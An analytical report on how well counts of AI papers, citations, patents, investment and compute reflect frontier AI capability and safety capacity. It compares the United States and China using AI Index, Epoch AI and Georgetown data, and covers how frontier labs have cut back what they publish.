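# How Well Publication, Citation, Patent and Investment Indicators Track Frontier AI Capability and Safety Capacity

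## What the indicators measure and how to judge them

Governments, think tanks and journalists compare countries and companies in artificial intelligence (AI) by counting scientific papers, citations, patents and money invested. Each count is an indicator, an observable number used in place of something people cannot measure directly. Readers of these comparisons usually want to know who can build the strongest models and, increasingly, who can keep them safe. Frontier AI capability is what a lab's or country's strongest general-purpose AI models can do, including models it has not released. Safety capacity is the people, computing power, methods and authority that a lab or country has for finding and reducing the risks of advanced AI.

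China leads the United States in AI papers and patents, while the United States leads in model capability. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts China first in AI papers, with 17.8% of the 2024 total against 7.3% for the United States. China also leads in citations and holds about three quarters of the AI patents granted that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines each model's scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In ECI data up to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

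Both findings can be true, because papers and patents are different things from models. The AI Index also separates them, putting China ahead in research and the United States ahead in notable models, which are models that Epoch AI lists for state-of-the-art results, historical importance, high citations or similar criteria. If models follow research, China's papers today could predict its models a few years from now, but that claim needs its own evidence.

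A few organisations produce most of these numbers. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, which has tracked the field since 2017 (Lynch, 2026, *Inside the AI Index*). Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory publishes data tools that map research by country and topic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers national data on AI research, investment and policy, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes patent statistics. Epoch AI covers models and computing power, and the AI Index takes its model counts from Epoch AI's list.

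Both legislators and news media use these indicators. Four US senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, for a way to judge American competitiveness. In response, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects indicators from seven existing frameworks, some of which merge many counts into one national rank. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) notes that media outlets and think tanks have cited the AI Index for years. Within days of the Index's 2026 edition, China's state news agency, Xinhua, published *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), which reports the Index's findings accurately. Those findings do not by themselves show that China has the strongest AI.

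### From inputs to capability

A lab builds a frontier model from four inputs: money, researchers, data, and computing power (compute). It uses them for research activity, such as running experiments, writing code and training trial models. Some of that activity produces outputs that outsiders can count, such as papers, patents and released models. Capability is a property of the models themselves, so counting outputs does not measure it.

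GAO sorts indicators in a similar way. A "driver" is an action or condition that causes or enables an outcome, such as investment in research or the number of researchers. A "signal" describes progress toward the outcome, and GAO puts papers, patents and notable models in this group. An indicator can be both. For example, GAO treats the number of AI researchers as a driver of research and a signal of workforce strength.

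| Indicator | Place on the chain | What one unit of it is |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Input | A dollar that investors or firms commit to AI |
| Compute | Input | An arithmetic operation in training, or one chip's worth of capacity |
| Conference submissions | Research activity | A paper that researchers send in for review |
| Papers | Output | A publication that a database or classifier labels as AI |
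| Patents | Output | An AI-related invention that a patent office protects |
| Citations | Use of an output | A later paper or patent that refers to an earlier one |
| Notable models | Output | A model on Epoch AI's curated list |
| Benchmark scores | Sample of capability | A model's result on a standard test |

A high count of AI papers or patents need not lead to a high count of notable models. Among 2024 AI papers with known author affiliations, Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% to universities and 11.5% to industry. In 2025, industry made 87 of the 95 notable models and universities on their own made one. Papers and models thus come largely from different organisations, and a country could double its paper count by expanding its universities without changing what its labs can build. AI patents can also cover things other than general-purpose models. The AI Index describes three as examples: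 a method for allocating computing resources in a cluster, a system for mapping hazards, and a display for a headset. All three use machine learning, but none is a general-purpose model.

Compute is much more closely tied to the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from the past decade that more compute builds better models, and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But compute is still an input. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that xAI used more than seven times as many operations to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4. Either the estimates are badly wrong or OpenAI's methods, data and staff made up the difference.

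### Why capability and safety capacity stay out of sight

A lab's frontier AI capability is what its best model can do, whether or not customers can use that model. A country's frontier capability is what the best model held by any of its labs can do, so additional weaker models do not raise it. Paper and patent totals add up output across the whole country, which is one reason large countries do well on them.

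The national figure also depends on how models are assigned to countries. Epoch AI's data assign Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and the United Kingdom. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 data. The finding that every frontier model is American holds if a shared model counts for each of its countries, but Britain then has frontier models too.

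Outsiders cannot observe a lab's capability directly, because labs keep some models to themselves or share them with only a few partners. Even with full access, testers would learn only how a model performs on the tasks they chose. Epoch AI compares its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to an IQ test. The index uses a statistical model to infer one underlying ability from scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring, and gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information. A model that excels in one speciality can still get a low ECI score.

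The choice of tasks can also change the apparent distance between countries. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights, performed about as well as the strongest models released four months before it. The average lag on the ECI is seven months.

Safety capacity is even harder to observe. For a lab, it consists of the staff who work on risk, the compute they may use, their methods for testing and monitoring models, and their authority to delay or stop a release. A lab can publish its methods while disclosing little about how much compute its safety staff get. Their authority is visible mainly when they use it even though doing so hurts the company. For a country, safety capacity includes the expertise in its labs and universities, the staff and budgets of public institutes,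 and the legal power to inspect models or restrict them.

A lab's safety record is not a reliable measure of its safety capacity. A lab with excellent safety staff may report no serious incidents, but so may a lab whose models are too weak to do much harm, or one that does not look for incidents. The capacity a lab needs also changes with its models, since a team that can manage the risks of one generation may be too small for the next. Existing rankings include little about safety capacity. GAO lists 27 example indicators for research and development. Twelve count papers, citations or patents, and one, "ethical AI research", comes close to covering safety.

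### Five tests for an indicator

How far an indicator can be trusted depends on what it leaves out (coverage), whether it measures what its users say it measures (construct validity), how late its data arrive (lag), how easily people can inflate it (resistance to gaming), and whether it can be used to distinguish one lab from another.

Coverage is the share of the relevant things that a count includes and places correctly. The AI Index counts only English-language papers, and in 2024 it could not assign a country to 39.3% of them, a jump it attributes to probable changes in the database's records. China's 17.8% share is therefore a minimum. It would be about 29% if the unassigned papers were divided among countries like the others, and 57% if China had written all of them. The US share fell by three percentage points in the same year, but it is unclear from the data how much of that fall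 was real and how much came from changes in the records. Lists of models are also incomplete, because Epoch AI selects models by hand and keeps adding old ones. The PDF of the AI Index chapter lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 and 35.

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim being made as well as the number. A paper count can support the claim that China publishes the most AI papers, but the claim that China is ahead in AI also needs an argument linking papers to whatever "ahead" means. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a method for examining that link. Its researchers compared publication growth in three subfields (image synthesis, speaker recognition, and re-identification,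 which is the matching of one person or object across images) with benchmark results to find out whether more research was bringing better performance. This comparison works best in a narrow field with an agreed test, and is much harder for general-purpose models because their tests are disputed.

Lag is the time between an event and its appearance in an indicator. The AI Index of April 2026 has patent data only up to 2024, and most AI patents receive their first citation from a later patent after two to three years. A count that arrives more than a year late cannot track who is ahead when the lead is seven months. Inputs have the opposite problem, because money that a lab commits this year may not show in a model until much later. A fair comparison of investment, patents and models therefore has to use figures from different years, and the right offset is uncertain.

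Resistance to gaming matters because people respond to measurement. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities try to use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law.

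In the 1990s the Australian government began to distribute part of its university research funding by number of publications. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that Australian output had risen, most of all in journals with low citation impact. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case in 2017 and disputed that quality had suffered. Both sides accept that a funding formula can change how much researchers publish, which makes paper counts an unreliable measure of research strength across countries with different formulas.

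A practical way to compare indicators on this test is to ask how easily someone could raise each number without improving what it is meant to measure. Publishing an extra paper takes few resources. An extra large training run requires chips and electricity whatever the motive, although its owner can easily keep it secret. Benchmarks fall somewhere between, since a developer can tune a model to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight (downloadable) models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, the same bias would overstate China's position on the ECI.

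An indicator can pass all these tests for countries and still be useless for predicting which lab will train the next frontier model. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, Stanford HAI credits Google and Stanford University with seven each, and Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with five each. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 15 organisations in its chart of top-cited work. Benchmarks distinguish labs better, but when two models both score near 0% or near 100% on a test, the scores barely distinguish them. The ECI combines many tests of different difficulty partly to address this, though its scores still contain error. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 (148.8 to 157.2) and Gemini 3 Pro (151.5 to 159.4) overlap for most of their length, so the index cannot reliably rank OpenAI against Google DeepMind. It does place both ahead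 of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose V3.2 interval ends at 147.2.

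## Counting AI publications

A country's share of the world's AI papers depends on which database analysts use, how they decide which papers are about AI, how they assign papers to countries, and how they split credit when a paper's authors work in several countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its records from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, and counts the English-language papers that an automatic classifier labels as AI. This method gives about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. It also puts China's share at 17.8%, while other reasonable choices put it as high as 44%.

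### Choosing a database

OpenAlex covers journal articles, conference papers and preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Its main commercial rivals, Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus, index a selected set of journals and conferences. *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex* describes both as largely biased towards English, so they undercount research that countries publish in other languages.

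According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, Georgetown's Merged Academic Corpus holds more than 280 million articles from five sources, including OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and the preprint server arXiv. The same paper often appears in several sources, so the Observatory merges two records if they match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier, or on one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. A merged paper keeps its earliest year. For example, a paper posted as a preprint in December 2023 and presented at a conference in July 2024 counts only in 2023. Without merging, it would count once in each year.

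Publication totals also change when a database changes its sources. The Emerging Technology Observatory lost roughly 7% of its publications when it dropped Web of Science in 2025, although its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the loss as fairly even across regions and fields.

Limiting a count to selective venues can reverse the ranking of countries. For the CSET study *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) collected about 88,000 papers accepted by leading AI conferences since 2010. Of these, 45% had an author at an American institution and 25% had one at a Chinese institution. But China's share of all AI papers in Georgetown's corpus was more than twice the American share under every classification method tested. The data stop in the early 2020s, so they are better evidence of how much venue selection matters than of the current balance between the two countries.

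### Deciding what counts as AI

Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier, which compares a paper's title and abstract with a structured list of 15,000 computer science topics. One module finds exact matches with topic names. Another uses word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, to find related topics that the paper does not name. The classifier then removes outliers and adds the broader areas that the remaining topics belong to.

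Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) applies this classifier only to papers that OpenAlex places in computer science. It therefore leaves out AI work in other fields, and it doesn't distinguish papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) makes that distinction across more than 227 million works in 46 fields. A paper by a biologist who trained a neural network on protein data would count as using AI in the 2026 study, but could be missing from the AI Index.

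To test how much the choice of method matters, Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to 72.6 million papers. Keyword search looks for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in titles and abstracts. The fields-of-study method scores each paper by its similarity to texts describing academic subjects, drawn partly from Wikipedia. The arXiv classifier is a language model that the researchers trained on the subject tags arXiv's authors and editors assign. The cluster method groups papers by their citation links and labels a whole group as AI if most of its classified papers are about AI.

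| Method | Papers labelled AI | China's share | US share | Share of top AI conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.5 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.7 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.7 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
| Research clusters | 1.7 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

Of the five million papers that at least one of the four methods labelled as AI, all four agreed on only about 595,000. On arXiv papers that the researchers had kept out of training, the arXiv classifier reached 89% precision (the share of flagged papers that are AI papers) and 87% recall (the share of all AI papers that it finds). Keyword search reached 79% precision and 62% recall on arXiv papers. Keyword lists also become dated. In *Elsevier (Scopus) data*, the OECD's AI observatory gives "back-propagation algorithm" and "cohen-grossberg neural networks" as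 examples of the core terms behind its Scopus counts, and neither is likely to appear in the abstract of a paper about chatbots.

The American share barely changes with the method, while China's varies by nine percentage points. China's share falls in the same order as the proportion of Chinese-language papers each method picks up, which is 26% for keyword search, 21% for fields of study, 19% for the arXiv classifier and 16% for clusters. Much of the variation in China's share therefore probably comes from differences in how the methods cover Chinese-language papers.

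Even with one classifier, a percentage can change because the divisor changes. Stanford HAI reports that machine learning made up 75.7% of AI papers in 2023 and 37% in 2024, yet the number of machine learning papers rose from about 184,000 to 196,000. The 2023 figure divides by the number of papers. Dividing by the total number of topic labels reproduces the 2024 figure, and one paper can have several labels.

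### Full and fractional counting

Full counting gives one credit to every country with at least one author on a paper. Fractional counting divides a single credit equally among a paper's authors and assigns each share to the author's country. If a paper has two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university, full counting gives each country one credit, while fractional counting gives the United States two thirds of a credit and China one third.

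Stanford HAI and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics* both use full counting. This favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, because a country with one author on a ten-author paper gets as much credit as a country with the other nine. Full counting also rewards double appointments. Stanford HAI credits every country with which an author is affiliated, so a professor in Paris who takes a part-time post in Singapore can add to Singapore's count without doing any more research.

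Full counting gives a full credit to each country represented on a paper, so there are more credits than papers, and a country's share depends on which total is used. If a single paper with authors from two countries were the world's entire output, each country would have 100% of the papers but 50% of the credits. Stanford HAI's shares for 2024, including the unknown category, add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that they are shares of credits, although Stanford HAI calls them shares of publications.

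### Papers without a country

The AI Index takes an author's country from the institution on the paper or infers it from the author's recent publications. When neither works, the country is unknown. The unknown share nearly doubled between the 2025 edition, whose data end in 2023, and the 2026 edition, whose data end in 2024. In the table below, the rows for papers of known country are calculated from Stanford HAI's figures. For example, China's 2024 share in those rows is 17.76% divided by 60.75%, the share of all papers with a known country.

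| | 2023 (2025 edition) | 2024 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown country | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China, share of all papers | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| China, share of papers of known country | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, share of all papers | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| United States, share of papers of known country | 11.6% | 12.0% |

When the unknown papers are left out, the apparent fall of more than five points in China's share disappears, and the American share rises slightly. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, a post from Göttingen's university library, describes records that list authors but not their affiliations. This supports Stanford HAI's view that changes in the database explain the rise in unknowns.

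The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (April 2026) gives 23.2% as the 2026 report's figure for China's share of publications, but that is the 2023 figure from the 2025 edition. The same sentence gives China 20.6% of citations, which is the 2024 figure from the 2026 edition, so the article mixes two different years. A reader who later sees the 17.8% figure could easily conclude that Chinese research had collapsed.

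The 29% figure depends on the assumption that papers of unknown country are distributed like the rest, which is doubtful. Schoeberl and colleagues could not identify a country for 35% of arXiv papers, against 13% of papers from top AI conferences. Preprints may therefore be overrepresented among the unknowns, and American authors are much more common on arXiv than Chinese ones. Universities' share of China's AI papers with a known affiliation also fell from 84.5% to 54.7% in a single year, which is too fast to be a real change. Either university papers lost their affiliation data more often than others, or OpenAlex changed how it classifies institutions.

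China's first place is more certain than the size of its lead. For the United States to match China in 2024, its share of the papers whose country is unknown would have to be about 27 percentage points higher than China's. In the CSET data, which cover all subjects, the United States leads China by about 25 points among arXiv papers whose country is known. If the papers of unknown country had the same mix, China would still lead, but by less than one point.

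China's share is higher in data without an unknown category. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses fractional counts that the OECD's observatory derives from OpenAlex. In these data, China's share in 2024 is 33.1%, and the American share works out to about 11%. The remaining gap between 29% and 33.1% could come from the counting rule, the OECD's narrower definition of AI, or the unknown papers, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

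### Language and delay

The AI Index counts only English-language publications, which probably understates China's output more than that of most other large countries. Other datasets have the same gap. Georgetown's corpus once covered more Chinese journals, but the Emerging Technology Observatory has lost access to many of them, which it attributes to Chinese policies. The omission matters a good deal for measuring how much research China does, but less for tracking frontier models, because leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their technical reports in English.

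Publication data also take time to become complete. Stanford HAI found that databases sometimes don't capture all of a year's publications until the middle of the next year, so its 2025 edition stopped at 2023. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), which draws on the same Georgetown data, still ended in 2023 after an update in October 2025.

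Preprints reduce the delay in publication counts because they can enter a database soon after their authors post them, but they also make recent figures less stable. In Stanford HAI's data, conferences' share of AI papers fell from 34.3% in 2023 to 23.8% in 2024. Part of that fall may reverse, because papers often appear first as preprints and the database links them to a conference or journal only later.

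### Counts that grow faster than research

A country can also raise its paper count without doing more research, most directly by paying for papers. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu studied the reward policies of 100 Chinese universities and reported in 2017 that the average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* had reached almost $44,000. In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to rely less on paper counts in evaluations. In Hung's data, China's share of AI papers still rose from 20.6% in 2020 to 33.1% in 2024, so cash bonuses were probably not the main cause of the growth. Publication requirements for promotion and graduation may have had a similar effect, however.

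Paper mills, which sell authorship of fabricated or worthless papers, inflate publication counts. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature took about 15 years to double. AI journals have been among the targets. In 2023 Wiley closed four journals of its Hindawi subsidiary that paper mills had compromised, including *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*, and Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles that year. OpenAlex flags retracted papers but keeps them in its catalogue, so they stay in a count unless the analyst removes them.

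Language models have also made genuine papers quicker to write. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science abstracts by September 2024. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found later that year that researchers who adopted these tools then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, with larger gains for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Much of this use is legitimate help with writing in a second language. But each researcher now produces more papers than before, and the increase differs between countries, so a rising national share of papers no longer implies a proportional rise in research.

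Conference submissions have grown even faster than publications. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The January 2026 AAAI conference received about 29,000 for its main track, roughly 20,000 of them from China. Few of these papers appear to be fully AI-generated. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection software, analysed 19,490 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and classified about 1% as fully AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI-generated. Authors resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, so submission totals count some papers several times.

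Organisers have responded with rules that change the numbers again. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its moderators had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. The IJCAI 2026 conference introduced a $100 fee for each submission, waived for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else. A drop in preprints after such a rule is weak evidence that people are doing less research. The AI Index's publication data end in 2024, so they do not yet reflect the surge or the new rules.

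### What paper counts track

Paper counts are most useful as a rough measure of the size and training of a research workforce. Doctoral students learn to do research partly by writing papers, and universities publish most AI papers. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's report. Over the same two years, the number of AI papers worldwide rose by about 27%, calculated from Stanford HAI's growth rates. The two figures cover different populations, so they are consistent with a link but do not establish one. Paper counts also have a practical advantage over other workforce measures, because students have reason to publish even where governments and companies disclose little about their staff.

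Hung argues that publications are a leading indicator of technological capability because they record new methods and supply open knowledge that later technology builds on. But anyone can use that knowledge, so the country that publishes a method may not benefit most from it. A large trained workforce helps a country build frontier models only if some of those workers join organisations with enough computing power to train such models. In 2024, about 63% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry, where the leading labs publish only part of their work. The work of researchers closest to frontier models is therefore among the least likely to appear in paper counts.

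## What frontier labs publish and what they withhold

A company that finds a better way to train models can publish the method or keep it for its own products. Publishing helps the company recruit researchers, but it also gives the method to any competitor with enough chips to use it. The more a method improves the company's models, the more the company loses by sharing it. Paper counts can therefore fail to track capability where it is highest, because a lab may publish less as its methods become more valuable.

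Technology companies accepted this drawback for about a decade. They recruited academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After ChatGPT set off a commercial race, the leading firms began asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

### Industry's share of papers

Companies make more than nine in ten notable models but write only about one in nine AI papers. In Stanford HAI's data, their share of papers is higher in the United States, at about a quarter, and in China, at 18%. These shares exclude papers without a known affiliation, which may include lab reports that list hundreds of names without individual affiliations.

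Companies also write fewer of the most influential papers. Stanford HAI credits industry with 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers for 2021, 19 for 2022 and six for 2024. The six are probably papers that companies wrote on their own, because Stanford HAI counts collaborations between companies and universities separately, and Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Part of the fall may therefore reflect more joint papers rather than more secrecy.

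Conference data also point to a decline in industry's share of papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examines experimental papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share has dropped by 14% since 2020, while other researchers' engagement with industry-funded papers has risen.

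The papers that companies still publish are not a random sample of their research. Since 2018, industry papers at the five conferences have documented their experiments better than academic papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests as one explanation that the remaining industry papers are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, an analyst who judges a lab by its conference papers mainly sees the work that matters least to its products.

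Labs also disclose less about their models than they used to. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code and four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Missing disclosures can distort trends. The largest reported parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model) have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading labs have stopped reporting theirs, so Stanford HAI thinks the reported counts understate the real growth.

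### How lab policies changed

When OpenAI started in December 2015, it encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but that it would share more safety and policy research. It still disclosed GPT-3's size and the make-up of its training data in a 2020 conference paper. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method. It cited both competition and safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

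Google began to limit publication at about the same time. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then Dean had run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had further restricted publication. It placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind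 nearly all current language models, in 2017. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. Six months is almost as long as the average gap that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models, so competitors may already have matched the methods in an embargoed paper by the time it comes out.

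In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It does publish much of its safety research, so its publication record resembles that of a safety institute, although it sells some of the world's strongest models.

Meta stayed open for longer. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing models cost Meta little because selling access to them was not its business. That month Meta published a long paper on how it had trained Llama 3. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published only a blog post and a short model card. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and that autumn The Information reported that Meta had added a further review for papers from FAIR, its long-standing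 research group.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation that Stan (2026) describes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Some models remain unreleased, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that employees of both companies fear some of these are too unsafe to release.

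Secrecy may drive staff away from a lab. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) cites researchers at Zeki, a talent data company, who think that tighter publication rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal to research-minded people. But this explanation fits Zeki's own figures poorly, because a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which also withholds its capabilities research. Pay or the chance to work on stronger models could explain these moves.

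### What a missing paper means

Labs also withhold weak results, so silence is not necessarily a sign of strength. In the Financial Times report, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

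A lab that publishes nothing on a topic may have found a valuable method, an embarrassing result or nothing at all. It may also think publication would be dangerous, or fear that describing its training data would invite copyright lawsuits. An outsider needs to see the lab's models to choose between these explanations. Anthropic's silence about its training methods looks like a sign of strength because its models perform well, but an outsider could learn very little from the same silence at a start-up without a model. Someone who already knows how well the models perform, however, has little need to interpret the missing papers.

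### Which documents databases count

Labs describe their work in several kinds of document, and publication databases treat them differently.

| Document | Who checks it before publication | Where it appears | Whether databases index it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Independent reviewers | Journal or conference | Usually |
| Technical report, on how a lab built a model and how well it performs | The lab itself | arXiv or the lab's website | OpenAlex does if the report is on arXiv; Scopus and Web of Science leave preprints out of their main collections |
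| System card, on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests | The lab itself, sometimes with outside testers | Usually the lab's website | Usually only if the lab also posts it on arXiv |
| Blog or social media post | The lab or the employee | The web | Rarely |

The same research can appear first as a technical report and later as a peer-reviewed paper. DeepSeek posted its technical report on R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The team added details about the training data and the model's safety in response to the reviewers. When a technical report isn't peer reviewed, the lab alone decides what to include.

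Where a lab posts a document can determine whether publication counts include it. OpenAI put the system card for its o1 model on arXiv, where databases can find it, while Anthropic publishes its system cards on its own website. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet a counterexample, found with the model Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding open problem. A database of papers would have missed the announcement because, as Hammersley (2026) points out in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Alpöge chose a tweet over a preprint.

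The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin criticised OpenAI's release of 700 AI-generated mathematics papers, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). The papers are evidence of what OpenAI's model can do, but they do not explain how the company trained it. Most would also fall outside the AI Index's paper count, which covers AI papers within computer science.

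A paper count does not reflect how many people worked on each paper. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 contributors but counts as one paper, the same as a workshop paper by a single student.

### Labs that publish their methods

Many Chinese developers publish far more about their models than the leading American labs. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) finds that most Chinese labs publish their models' source code and weights, the learned values that let anyone run a model. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 gives the model's total size (671 billion parameters), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or words and pieces of words) and the chip time for training (2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s). OpenAI withheld the equivalent figures for GPT-4.

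This openness has commercial reasons. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps attract talented people. A lab behind the frontier also gives up less by publishing, because the leaders may already know much of what it reveals. Openness is therefore no more reliable than secrecy as a sign of a lab's strength.

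Developers that publish a model's weights may still withhold its training code. At most 15 of the notable models of 2025 came with training code. China made 30 notable models that year, so at least half of those lacked it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the questions and the list of companies also changed, so growing secrecy may not explain the whole fall.

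There is limited evidence that Chinese labs have become more closed. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, without releasing the weights. But Luong described open publication as still the norm in March 2026, and DeepSeek published a paper on its V4 model the following month. If Chinese labs generally published less, the gap between Chinese paper counts and Chinese capability would be harder to interpret, because outsiders rely on the details DeepSeek now publishes to check the two against each other.

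### What DeepSeek's authors had published before

DeepSeek's openness let researchers ask whether earlier publications could have revealed the lab's strength. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) set out to test the common story that DeepSeek had succeeded with young, inexperienced researchers. They collected the names of 223 contributors to five DeepSeek papers and found 211 of them in OpenAlex.

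The study's data point to a more experienced team. The median DeepSeek contributor had 249 citations, and the median among the 31 people who worked on all five papers, whom the study calls the Key Team, was 501. OpenAI's o1 system card lists 265 authors, with a median of 338. By this measure, DeepSeek's full team had fewer citations than OpenAI's, and only the Key Team had more. Comparing a core group with another lab's full list favours the core group. The averages differ greatly (about 1,060 for DeepSeek and 4,400 for OpenAI) because a few OpenAI authors have very large citation counts.

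Timing also weakens the finding. Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, so the totals could already include citations to DeepSeek's own 2024 papers. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026), which covers seven papers and 356 authors, puts the median at 681 citations and attributes the rise partly to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 work received. These totals cannot show how an analyst would have rated the team before its models became famous. The update also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, well above the 501 in the original study.

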